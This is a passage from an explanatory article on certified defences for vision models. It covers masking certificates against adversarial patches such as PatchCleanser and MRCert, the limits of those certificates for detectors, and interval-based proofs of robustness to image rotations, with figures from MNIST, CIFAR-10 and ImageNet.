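For a patch half as wide, about 0.5% of the picture, MRCert's last figure rises to 38.7%. The researchers also attacked 500 pictures with real patches of that smaller size. Among the pictures whose label the patch had changed, MRCert issued a certificate with the correct label for 35.1%, and PatchCURE did so for none. The certificate guarantees only that the label matches the one given to the clean picture, and that label can be wrong.

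### What a certificate assumes

A certificate covers one patch, no larger than a stated size, and PatchCleanser's main results also assume that the patch is square. The proof doesn't cover an attack that breaks any of these assumptions. Size is the hardest to set in advance, because a sticker takes up more of the picture as the camera approaches. A sticker that fills 2% of the frame at 10 metres fills 8% at 5 metres. Larger masks extend the proof to larger patches, but they hide more of the object. When the patch could be half as wide and half as tall as the picture, Xiang and colleagues certified only 20.5% of pictures.

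The proof can also cover other shapes and numbers of patches if the set of masks is large enough. On a sample of 500 ImageNet pictures, the certified share was 68.2% for a square covering 1% of the picture and 49.8% when the attacker could use any rectangle of up to that area. The share was 45.8% for two squares of 1% each, compared with 63.2% for a single 2% square. Certifying against two patches requires checking combinations of four masks.

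Object detectors are harder to protect because each picture may contain many objects. In the 2025 benchmark, two certified defences scored 68.5 and 69.2 against a strong patch attack on YOLOv3, while NutNet and NAPGuard, which offer no proof, scored above 87. That attack was not adaptive, so the comparison favours the uncertified defences. The running time of one certified method also grows exponentially with the number of patches.

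### Why rotations need a different proof

A mask cannot undo a rotation or a warp. Both can move pixels throughout the picture, so whatever the mask leaves uncovered still differs from the original.

Certificates for faint noise do not help either, because even a slight rotation can turn a pixel on a sharp edge from black to white. A noise limit loose enough to allow that change at every pixel would also allow a photograph of something else. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), which deals with changes of camera viewpoint, makes the same general point that the rotations of a picture do not form the kind of set that noise limits describe.

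Researchers limit the range of angles and work out what values each pixel could take. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, calculate a pixel's brightness at several angles, then draw one straight line just below these values and another just above. The brightness might still cross a line between the sampled angles, so the program moves the lines apart by a safe margin.

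Suppose a pixel's brightness is 0.03 above the lower line in the middle of a one-degree interval, and this gap can change by at most 0.1 per degree. At the ends of the interval, half a degree away, the gap could be as small as 0.03 − 0.05 = −0.02. Lowering the line by 0.02 keeps it at or below the brightness throughout the interval. A second program then uses the limits for all the pixels to calculate limits on the network's score for each label. It certifies the picture if the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score.

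Shorter intervals give tighter limits. For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way on MNIST, the method certified 86% of the digits with six-degree intervals. With one-degree intervals it certified 98%, which was every digit the network had labelled correctly. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, the network labelled 74% of unaltered pictures correctly and the method certified 65%. On TinyImageNet, a harder collection of small photographs, it certified only 18% for rotations of up to 5 degrees. Each of these figures comes from 100 pictures.

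The new method was 526 times as fast as its predecessor on one MNIST test. Cohen and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, eventually want to verify networks that find the runway as an aircraft lands, but the method does not yet cover such detectors.

Engstrom and colleagues' voting over rotated copies worked on full-size ImageNet photographs, but it came with no proof of robustness. Free-form warps such as stAdv's are even harder to rule out with a proof. A rotation is described by one number, which a proof can divide into intervals, but a warp that moves each pixel separately needs two numbers per pixel, or about 100,000 for a 224 × 224 picture.

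### Is a local attack easier to correct than faint noise?

One small patch may be as strong as the attacker likes, but it leaves most of the picture untouched, so a mask that removes it still leaves a classifier with reliable evidence. Faint noise across the whole picture remains, in part, in every masked version. The proof behind PatchCleanser, a masking defense, therefore fails at the step that compares a masked version with the clean picture.

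This advantage shrinks as the altered region grows. A mask that covered an adversarial outfit would also cover most of the person wearing it. The filters that Zhang and colleagues tested did little against such clothes. PBCAT, whose training included both patches and faint noise over the whole picture, did much better, but training on patches alone gave almost no protection against clothes.

PatchCleanser's proof holds whether or not people can see the patch, provided that the patch fits under a mask. This includes bright toaster stickers and IAP's nearly invisible patches. The proof doesn't cover warps, even ones that anyone would notice.
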